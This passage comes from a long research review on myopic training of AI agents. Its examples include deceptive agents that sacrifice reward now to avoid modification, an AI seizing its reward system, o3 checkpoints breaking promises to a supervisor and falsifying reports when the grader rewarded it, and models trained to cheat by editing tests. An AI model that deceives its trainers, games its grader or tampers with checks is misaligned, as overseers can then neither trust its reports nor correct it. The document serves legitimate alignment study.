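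This concession greatly weakens the argument for agents that outperform everyone who could judge them. By 2025, Shah was making a stronger case for approval as senior author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, who test approval as a training method. They propose it specifically for agents whose strategies people may not understand well enough to evaluate safely.

### Copying the overseer

Hubinger proposed to solve the manipulation problem differently, by not judging the agent's outputs by their results. In imitative amplification, the overseer writes their own answer to a question, and the model's score depends on how closely its answer matches the overseer's. The overseer may think hard about the long-term effects of their own answer, but never estimates the effects of the model's answer.

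In the novel example, the overseer would write a paragraph and the model would try to match it. Planning propaganda for later chapters would help the model match it only if the overseer was planning the same thing. The model could still learn to do long tasks well, because the answers it copies come from someone who thinks about the long term.

Ngo accepted that the manipulation argument doesn't apply to this method, but did not expect the method to compete with other ways of training. If the overseer is pursuing some goal X, a model could also match the overseer's answers in two ways, by predicting what the overseer would do or by pursuing X itself. Ngo asked what in the training would favour the first over the second.

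Hubinger replied that the difference matters for the kind of behaviour that short-sighted reasoning should prevent. A model whose objective is the lowest error over many episodes may give a simpler answer than the overseer would, so that later answers are easier to match. Doing this doesn't help a model whose objective is only to match the present answer. This explains why one would want the second model, but doesn't show that imitation training produces it. Hubinger was more interested in how the model reasons than in how it is trained, and thought that far-sighted training might also produce a short-sighted model.

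Imitation can go wrong for reasons unrelated to time. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a model that sees a person buying paperclips, infers that people like to acquire them, and converts the universe into paperclips. The model's objective at every step is still to copy the overseer, but it has learned the wrong account of what the overseer does, and a short horizon can't fix that.

### Short-sighted agents that give up reward

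The same post gives several reasons why an agent that cares only about its present reward might still act for the future. Most involve variations on the post's example of a button that gives +1 reward now and −10 in the next episode, which a short-sighted agent should press. An agent that doesn't press it resembles a deceptive one, because it gives up reward now to get more later.

But suppose a short-sighted agent believes that its predecessor reasoned in the same way. If it decides to press, it can infer that the predecessor pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it decides to refrain, it can infer that the predecessor also refrained, leaving it with 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though the agent doesn't care about any later episode. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would still press, because its choice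 can't change what the predecessor did.

Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose a press gives +1 immediately but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that isn't sure which step it is on gains 1 by pressing but loses 10 if it is already past step 1,000, so it refrains if it puts the probability of that above 10%.

The post's other example of uncertainty is a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player has reason to defect even though both do better if they cooperate. Alice and Bob each care only about the present round, but there is a 50% chance that their actions get swapped. Alice's expected payoffs are:

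| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no swapping | 1 | −1 |
| Defect, no swapping | 2 | −1 |
| Cooperate, 50% chance of a swap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect, 50% chance of a swap | 0.5 | −1 |

Alice never does worse by defecting when there is no swapping, but with swapping she does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, because if she defects, she may be defecting against herself. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may behave deceptively because of what it would gain if it were in training.

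In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. "Stop" gives the present agent +1 and ends the run, while "deference" gives it −1 and the previous agent +10. An agent that already exists might press "deference", even though it would seem to do best by stopping. It may suspect that it is only a simulation, which the previous agent is using to decide whether to let it exist, and press "deference" to improve its chances.

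Finally, a model could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a model is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe. The post argues that goals that mimic deception in this way are unlikely to matter in practice, because training would have to arrive at a rather complicated goal when simpler ones were available.

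The proposed remedy is a "dumb decision theory", a way of making decisions that ignores these subtler considerations. An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, break its deals with other agents and never doubt where or when it is. Ordinary causal reasoning already meets several of these conditions, but a causal reasoner might not stay that way, because it could gain by rewriting itself to reason differently.

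In a later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, a reader argues that current training favours several of the desired traits. The reader expects policy-gradient methods, which reinforce individual actions, to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in these dilemmas if training includes similar situations. The reader still worries about agents that are unsure whether they are in a simulation, and about long-term values prevailing as an agent reflects on its goals.

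Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering an AI that cares only about the return credited to its present action. Such an AI could hardly take over the world with one action, so it would need a series of them. At the last step, it could seize the reward system and credit the reward to that action alone, so it would have little reason to take the earlier steps. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring. An AI that controlled the reward system would give up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier actions too, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough to motivate them. Redwood Research also expects short-sighted goals to be unstable under reflection, because they give an AI less reason to preserve them than long-term goals do.

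### Far-sighted goals from short-sighted training

The agents in these examples keep their short-sighted goals, but training might also fail to produce such goals. The 2023 post *Non-myopia stories* describes six ways a model could end up without short-sighted goals or act as if it lacked them. The post calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode. Most of its cases involve an AI that collects stamps and receives a reward each evening for that day's stamps.

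- A language model could adopt the goals of someone it simulates. If a user asks how Elon Musk would run a business, a model that keeps up the simulation will also simulate his long-term plans.
- Training may favour simple goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today".
- A second layer of selection can reward patience. Suppose that ordinary training updates 100 stamp collectors every 10 days, and every 50 days the best 50 replace the rest. Collectors that give up stamps early on in order to have more later may survive this selection.
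- A short-sighted AI can trade with someone who cares about the future. A dealer might offer it stamps today if it makes sure that the dealer gets paid tomorrow.
- The reward may contain a forecast. If a programmer scores new software features by how many users they will attract, an AI can score well by predicting and pursuing user growth.
- Caring about the future may increase reward now. A collector that wants only blue stamps misses other stamps and scores badly. If it wanted blue stamps for all time, it might collect every colour during training so that nobody modifies it, and score better.

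In the comments, one reader ranked simplicity and selection as the most likely routes and trade as the least likely, and the post's author found this reasonable. Experiments with small learners have produced the selection effect. Trade includes deals between versions of the AI on different days, each expecting the others to reason the same way. But training should work against any such deal that lowers the day's reward.

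Carlsmith examines the simplicity argument in more detail. Training doesn't directly push a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode, but goals don't normally come with time limits, and adding one may take extra work. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care whether someone solves it later.

The model may also measure time differently from its developers. For example, it might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, which could take any number of days. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, since an episode is a period of calendar time.

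However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem gets no credit for a solution if it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can also test for such goals by offering a model the chance to give up gold coins now for more coins later, and training it not to accept if it does. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal may recognise the offer as a test and refuse it.

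Carlsmith is less convinced by the blue-stamp argument. Gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. If a step made the collector care about a day and one minute instead of one day, it would still have no time to escape modification, so it would gain nothing by hiding its preference for blue. Carlsmith compares the collector to someone who mainly wants to spend time with family in the near future. Probably no tiny change to that person's brain would make them devote themselves to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, people have found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

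Longer episodes probably increase the risk. Carlsmith considers training where rewards depend on what happens over a month. Such training still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years, but it gives the model more practice at predicting and planning for later events, which would be useful if the model acquired a longer-term goal.

### Must a useful objective be far-sighted?

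An agent will do useful preparation only if something gives it a reason to prepare. This leads to the objection that any objective strong enough to be useful is already far-sighted, so short-sighted training can be safe only by being useless.

The objection does not hold for every useful task. A system that picks advertisements without affecting which pages come next needs no foresight, and Ngo excluded agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories, from much of the argument. The objection is more plausible for agents that carry out long tasks. On the five-step machine, any approval function that leads a one-step agent to prepare must rate preparing above working, although preparing earns nothing at that step, so the rating has to contain the information about the future.

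But the overseer's rating can include a forecast of later events without giving the agent an incentive to control them, so the one-step agent still differs from an ordinary far-sighted one. This difference matters little when the overseer can't tell good preparation from bad, which is likely to happen more often as the agent's abilities further exceed the overseer's. The objection is therefore strongest for the most capable agents. When the overseer understands an agent's actions, approval can reward useful preparation and still discourage tampering.

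Carlsmith raises a further difficulty that arises even when the overseer's forecasts are good. Suppose a company wants an AI to maximise the company's profit over the next year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the company rewards actions that seem likely to increase profit. The AI might learn to please the people who rate it, but if they are hard to fool, pursuing long-term profit itself may earn the most reward.

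Carlsmith notes that if an overseer could forecast perfectly, rating an action today could produce exactly the same updates as waiting to see the results. Carlsmith still defines the episode by consequences that have actually occurred, so under that definition, training on short episodes can produce an agent with a much longer horizon.

Imperfect forecasts are also risky because raters may be able to tell that an AI's decisions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will also do a lot of harm elsewhere. An AI that cares about avoiding the harm would then get the same reward as one that doesn't. Raters could tell the two apart by waiting three years, but the harm would already have happened.

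## Experiments on learners trained to ignore the future

Experiments can settle part of this dispute. In an early attempt, described in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained very simple learners to count only the present reward, in tasks where giving up some of it would increase later reward. Plain training mostly worked as intended, but adding a common method for tuning the learners often made them sacrifice present reward for later reward anyway.

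"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes that a learning system causes in its own later inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 should hide every incentive to change later inputs, because such changes can improve only later rewards, which the learner then ignores.

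### A game against one's past self

In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent itself, one step earlier. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating, so an agent that counts only the present reward should defect whatever it did before. But cooperating also adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating reduces the present reward by 1/2 and adds a discounted future reward of γ, so it is worthwhile when γ is above 1/2. Cooperating plays the same role here as preparing does on the endless work-or-prepare machine,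 which has the same threshold. A learner with γ = 0 therefore fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy is one adjustable number that determines how likely it is to defect. The plain learner used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. With γ = 0, it almost never learned to cooperate.

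Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training (PBT), which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the game. After every T steps, it overwrites the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. Each learner still had a γ of 0, and PBT compared them only on their reward at the last step of each interval. Even so, large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations, because they contain more unusually cooperative learners, and with shorter intervals, because they allow more rounds of copying.

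A second test had the same structure but involved prediction. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number became perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner could accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to make its next task easier. Learners trained with plain gradient descent did not do this, but those trained with PBT often did.

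### Selection and correlation

PBT can favour cooperation simply because it evaluates results over a longer span than the learner does. A learner that tends to cooperate has usually just cooperated when it reaches the last step of the interval, and gets 0, while a habitual defector gets −1/2. PBT therefore copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator's own updates were pushing it towards defection. The patient stamp collectors in *Non-myopia stories* would survive by the same mechanism.

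To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the first to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer span caused it.

PBT, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it compared the learners on a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between past and present actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so its present reward tends to be higher, even though cooperating now lowers that reward.

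Their worked example has five learners that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2, so PBT copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy gets 1/2, but the original is now playing against its own previous defection and gets −1/2. PBT overwrites the original with the copy, so there are still two defectors. From then on, both play against their own previous defections and get −1/2, while the other three learners still get 0. Applying the rule for a few more steps replaces both defectors with copies of the cooperators.

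Correlation can also have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning with γ = 0, which here means keeping an average of the rewards received for each action. The learner chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

The averages mislead the learner because they give too much weight to defections that followed defections and to cooperation that followed cooperation. The learner should compare the two actions within one row of the table. While it is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2, so defecting starts to look better and the learner switches. But in a run of defections, each one after the first earns −1/2. The average for defecting soon drops below the average for cooperating, and the learner switches back. In the runs that failed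 the test, both averages stayed near −0.07.

The Q-learning result is more fragile than it appears from "three of five". In a larger set of runs, reported in an appendix, 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues had also given every learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and began the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation seemed to last, even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. So in this set-up, correlation could sustain cooperation but needed the special start to produce it.

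A learner that could see its previous action would avoid this confusion, because it could keep a separate average for each row. The Q-learner behaves similarly to the superrational agent in *Open Problems with Myopia*, which treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. But the Q-learner does so by averaging, without reasoning about predecessors.

A developer who checked only γ would have found it correctly set to 0 in every failed run. The effective horizon depends on the whole training process, including any step that selects among learners, which supports Carlsmith's advice to work out the incentivized episode instead of assuming it. But PBT is an unusually strong case because it copies the learners' parameters directly, many times per run. Most tuning methods can only adjust settings, so they have less influence over what a learner does.

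### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy. This raises a competitor's score relative to the cooperator's, so PBT no longer selects for cooperation. Swapping also breaks the correlation between a learner's present reward and its own previous action, because the reward now depends on another learner's previous action.

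In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, except in a population of only ten learners with T = 1, where cooperation still reached up to 20%. With swapping, every Q-learner passed the test, even with the special start.

It failed in a more complicated environment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click. Every ten steps, PBT selected among 20 such networks for accuracy.

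With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, those trained with PBT had changed their users more if the accuracy was above 60%, but less if it was below. This makes it less likely that PBT's recommenders changed users only because they were better at predicting them.

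Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of these changes with PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge. All copies of the prisoner's dilemma keep the same rules, but a recommender that moves to a new copy may find an audience with different interests, for which its old predictions are wrong. Real audiences differ in the same way, so this failure is a more serious problem for context swapping than its partial failure with ten learners.

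The simulation is weak evidence about real recommenders. Krueger and colleagues call it extremely crude. They built it so that any recommendation would change the users, which means the experiment could show only whether PBT increases that change.

### Planning ahead in language models

Next-token training also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens, so a language model might learn to prepare for words it has not yet reached.

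*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's computation at the present token could help it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

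To tell these accounts apart, they trained some transformers with the learning signal from later predictions to earlier computation cut off, so that training did not reward pre-caching. The "myopia gap" is the difference in performance between these models and ordinary ones. In an artificial task that could be solved only by pre-caching, ordinary transformers learned to do it. On natural language, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs account. In larger models, pre-caching was no longer negligible.

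In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Just before the model started the second line of a couplet, its internal activity represented possible rhyming words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the model had chosen the final word in advance and was selecting earlier words to lead up to it. It's less clear that next-token training alone produced this ability, since commercial assistants go through further training afterwards.

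That study used elaborate tools on one model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for the same kind of planning and applies them to question answering as well as rhyme.

How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on what the task requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before its first output token contains about each of the tokens that follow. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information decreased steadily with distance and mostly concerned the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, where it helps to work backwards from the goal, the computation contained comparatively more information about distant tokens, both in a model trained only to predict the next token and in one trained to predict several tokens at once.

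All of this look-ahead helps with the current answer, unlike the cooperation of Krueger's learners. Someone writing a rhyming couplet usually has the rhyme in mind before starting the second line, so a model that works out the likely rhyme will also predict the earlier words of that line more accurately. The model gives up nothing by looking ahead, whereas a cooperating learner gave up 1/2 of a point at every step.

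Pre-caching comes closer to a sacrifice, because computation that a model uses for later tokens isn't available for the present one. But the model is only dividing its computation within a fixed text, whereas the learner in Krueger's prediction test made a worse prediction so that its next target would be easier. A language model would do something similar if it deliberately favoured a poor continuation to make the rest of the text more predictable. Training on existing text gives it no incentive to do this, and none of the planning tests above checked for it.

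### What reinforcement learning selects for

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is different because each token affects everything that follows. If the reward arrives at the end, training can favour early steps that help only later in the same answer. Researchers have recently also examined whether such training teaches models to pursue the reward itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. This is normally hard to observe, because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

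To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one thing and a developer or user who prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured the difference in behaviour between the two copies. The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

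They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

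They then set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to complete its assignment. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was as follows:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

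The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did, so it was not simply less honest.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose training history was known. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. This matched Redwood Research's impression that the Kimi version had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

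The o3 trend comes from one training run and may not be general. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean that the fine-tuning needed more work. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but doesn't necessarily do so.

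We can't infer much about a model's horizon from either result. Breaking the promise earns more reward within the same task, so at least three kinds of model would do it: one that seeks only the reward for its present action, one that seeks the highest reward for the whole episode, and one that satisfies the grader now so that it can avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. Redwood Research treats the first two as different threats, and the third is the deceptive model that short-sighted training was supposed to prevent. Højmark and colleagues deliberately made their definition cover both models that value reward for its own sake and models that use it as a means. Their tests were also mostly short programming tasks. Measuring horizon would require offering the model less reward now in exchange for more in a later episode. The button in *Open Problems with Myopia* offers the reverse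 trade, with more reward now and less in a later episode.

A second line of work tries to predict which traits will spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Finding out what gets rewarded and doing it is reinforced in every environment, so it gets more reinforcement than a trick that works in only one.

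*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

These predictions are about how widely a strategy works rather than how far ahead the model plans. A model could seek reward in every environment and still choose each action only for its immediate reward. Training in varied environments might also favour patience if many of them reward it.

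The Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution, could also be applied directly to patience. It splits the change in a trait's average level into a selection part, which depends on how the trait covaries with success, and a part for changes in the trait as it is passed on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation in an experiment that follows three internal features of a language model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The sign of each feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction in which selection would move it, but not how far.

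Krueger's game shows how this could affect horizon. Suppose half of a population always cooperates and half always defects. The cooperators get 0 and the defectors get −1/2, so the covariance between cooperation and reward is +1/8, and selection on reward favours cooperation. Yet any cooperator could defect and raise its next reward by 1/2. To find out whether a training run was making learners more patient, a researcher would therefore need to measure how patience correlates with reward across the whole run, since the reward from a single action can favour the opposite behaviour.

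## Language-model agents that choose step by step

A language-model agent carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a search or opening a file, and reading the result. Most agents that use tools choose one action at a time, which has become the de facto standard, as Otani, Bhutani and colleagues note in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this habit makes agents short-sighted. They treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a rule that always takes the action with the best immediate score, where the score reflects how plausible the action looks at that moment. (An agent that scored its actions by Q* would also choose one at a time, but its scores would include later rewards.)

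### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested this on question answering with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent could take three actions, following one link from the film to the director, another to a birthplace and a third to the country. A link from the film to the country where it was shot would give the wrong answer, but it might look more promising because it reaches a country in one step.

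The tests removed most other reasons for failure. The agent could see which links were available, each link always led to the same place, and the part of the graph it searched was certain to contain a valid path to the answer. Using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same scores, Wang and colleagues compared three strategies:

- Single step takes the link with the highest score.
- Beam search extends several paths at once and keeps the eight with the highest total scores so far.
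- Look-ahead simulates each available link plus one further move, and takes the link with the highest total over both.

The single-step agent's accuracy fell steeply as questions required more links. Beam search only delayed the fall, while look-ahead slowed it.

To locate the mistakes, Wang and colleagues identified "myopic traps" at the first step. A trap is a link with one of the highest immediate scores that makes the answer unreachable, or much further away than another link would. Every question with a trap also had a good first link. These are the averages over three sets of questions:

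| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Single-step choice and beam search have high trap rates partly because traps are defined by the same scores these agents follow. Look-ahead used the same scores but chose traps less than half as often, which is better evidence that looking an extra move ahead helped.

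Wang and colleagues then forced every agent's first step. The three strategies performed equally well after a correct link, and all failed after a trap. The failures are unsurprising wherever the trap had cut off the answer. The equal performance after a correct link suggests that the strategies differ mainly in their first choice. However, most of these questions need no more than four links, so few choices remained after the first. Later choices could matter much more in a task of a hundred steps.

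### How bad greedy choice can get

The paper also proves that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent scores action a above action b. Wang and colleagues construct an environment where neither action gives an immediate reward, but b leads to a reward of M at the next move and a leads to nothing. The greedy agent takes a and gets 0, so it misses a reward of M, which can be any size.

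Keeping more candidates does not solve this. Suppose the environment has nine decoy actions, each with a score of 1 and no later reward, and one good action with a score of 0 that leads to M. A beam of eight fills up with decoys and drops the good action before any reward appears. A beam of ten would keep the good action, but two more decoys would defeat that beam too.

An agent that looks one step ahead counts the reward for its present move and the next one, which is a horizon of two. It chooses correctly in the first environment because it sees the M that follows b. This horizon is too short for the work-or-prepare machine, where the two options tie over two steps and preparing is better only over three or more.

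An appendix shows that if an agent counts only the next k rewards in a task of H steps, the number of maximum-size rewards it misses in the worst case is at least (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down. For example, an agent that counts four rewards at a time in a 101-step task can miss 20 maximum-size rewards. The proof places each of these rewards one move beyond the agent's view.

These are worst-case results. The environment in each proof is constructed to make the given scores fail, so the proofs don't show how often real tasks have this structure. A good enough score can also replace most of the look-ahead. *Depth or Description?* (2026), which studies agents that choose what questions to ask, found that a one-step score nearly matched deeper search when the score already contained the information that mattered for the decision.

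### Planning again after every action

Wang and colleagues' own planner, FLARE, makes each decision as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The planner simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three moves deep.
3. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others.
4. The planner passes each score back to every action on the path, so an action's value is the average score of the paths that included it.
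5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, observes the result and plans again.

In the second stage, the planner has to divide its simulations between actions that have done well and actions it has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + 1.4√(log N(s)/(N(s, a) + 1))

where Q is the action's value so far, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and N(s, a) is the number that took the action. After ten simulations, an action tried once gets a bonus of 1.50 and an action tried eight times gets 0.71.

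The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models, each used in two agent frameworks:

| Question set | Single step | Beam search | Look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (mostly one or two links) | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| CWQ (typically two to four links) | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| GrailQA (more varied questions) | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

FLARE also chose traps at a rate of 17.8%, less often than look-ahead, and recovered from 29.7% of its first errors. In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, when GPT-4o chose one step at a time. FLARE's remaining failures were more often loops or early stops.

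FLARE beat the single-step strategy by 12.0 points on CWQ and 11.7 on WebQSP. If this advantage came mainly from seeing further ahead, we would expect it to be noticeably larger on CWQ, where the paths are longer. Some of the gain may come from having a model compare whole paths, which the simpler strategies don't do.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for ReAct, a standard step-by-step agent, and 73.5% for a tree search that committed to its whole plan. With 200 tasks per method, FLARE's 4.3-point lead over the tree search is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence for committing to one action at a time.

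A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, so training can apparently supply much of the foresight that FLARE calculates during the task. This weakens the paper's broader claim that long-horizon planning requires an explicit planner.

### Newer models and harder tests

Results for Llama 3.1 8B are a poor guide to what current agents can do. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with a large collection of tools, Llama scored 0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

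The best planning method also depends on the model. In *DisasterBench* (2026), frontier models did best when they searched over several possible plans, while small models usually did best choosing step by step. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 28.3% with a search method in which the model predicts the effects of its own actions. FLARE helped the same model, perhaps because its simulations on the knowledge graph used the true effects of actions. Planning further ahead with inaccurate predictions can make choices worse.

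Language models can sometimes plan well through ordinary reasoning, without a separate planner. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently found highly efficient plans for rearranging stacks of blocks and for disguised but equivalent problems. The paper interprets the model's written reasoning as a working memory for search. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), by contrast, the four models tested failed most problems of 2 to 30 actions, often because they attempted actions that were impossible at that point. The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times more without improving average success.

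A model may also write out a long look-ahead and then ignore it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models playing the board game four-in-a-row. They turned each model's reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered and tested which parts of the tree predicted its choice. For every model they could fit, a rule that evaluated only the position right after each candidate move predicted the model's choices better than one that also used the deeper moves.

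Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and putting back the deeper analysis made little further difference. This is fairly direct evidence of short-sighted choice, but it comes from a single game, and the restored paragraphs may already have contained conclusions from the deeper analysis.

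Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans in the internal activity of Qwen models. When a model had to decide whether a count was even or odd, the researchers could not predict its final answer better than chance until it had counted the last digit. This suggests that the model needs its written steps to work out the answer, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would give up an immediate gain for a later one.

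*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, on controlling a simulated robot and found no benefit from a separate planning stage. The model succeeded in 37 of 60 trials with the stage and 39 without it. Its successes fell from 35 to 31 when it had to choose its next movements before the current ones had finished. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to difficulty in anticipating the robot's future state, but both differences are small for 60 trials.

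*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a more demanding test. A model buys produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days, and some of its mistakes become costly only weeks later. In most tasks, for example, customers who receive incomplete deliveries gradually order less. After three weeks of 10% shortfalls, they have cut their orders by two-thirds.

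Only three of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, compared with $6,412 for the fixed rule and $10,795 for a scripted expert. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where delayed effects matter, so the results don't show how often such problems arise in ordinary business.

The models often identified a problem without acting on it. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. In 69 of 323 runs with customers who reacted to shortfalls, the model connected falling orders to its own earlier shortfalls, but it then protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. This count understates how well the models did, since some had protected most customers early on. Even so, failing to look ahead doesn't fully explain these results, because the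 models sometimes identified the delayed effect and still did not change what they bought.

### Constraints from many turns ago

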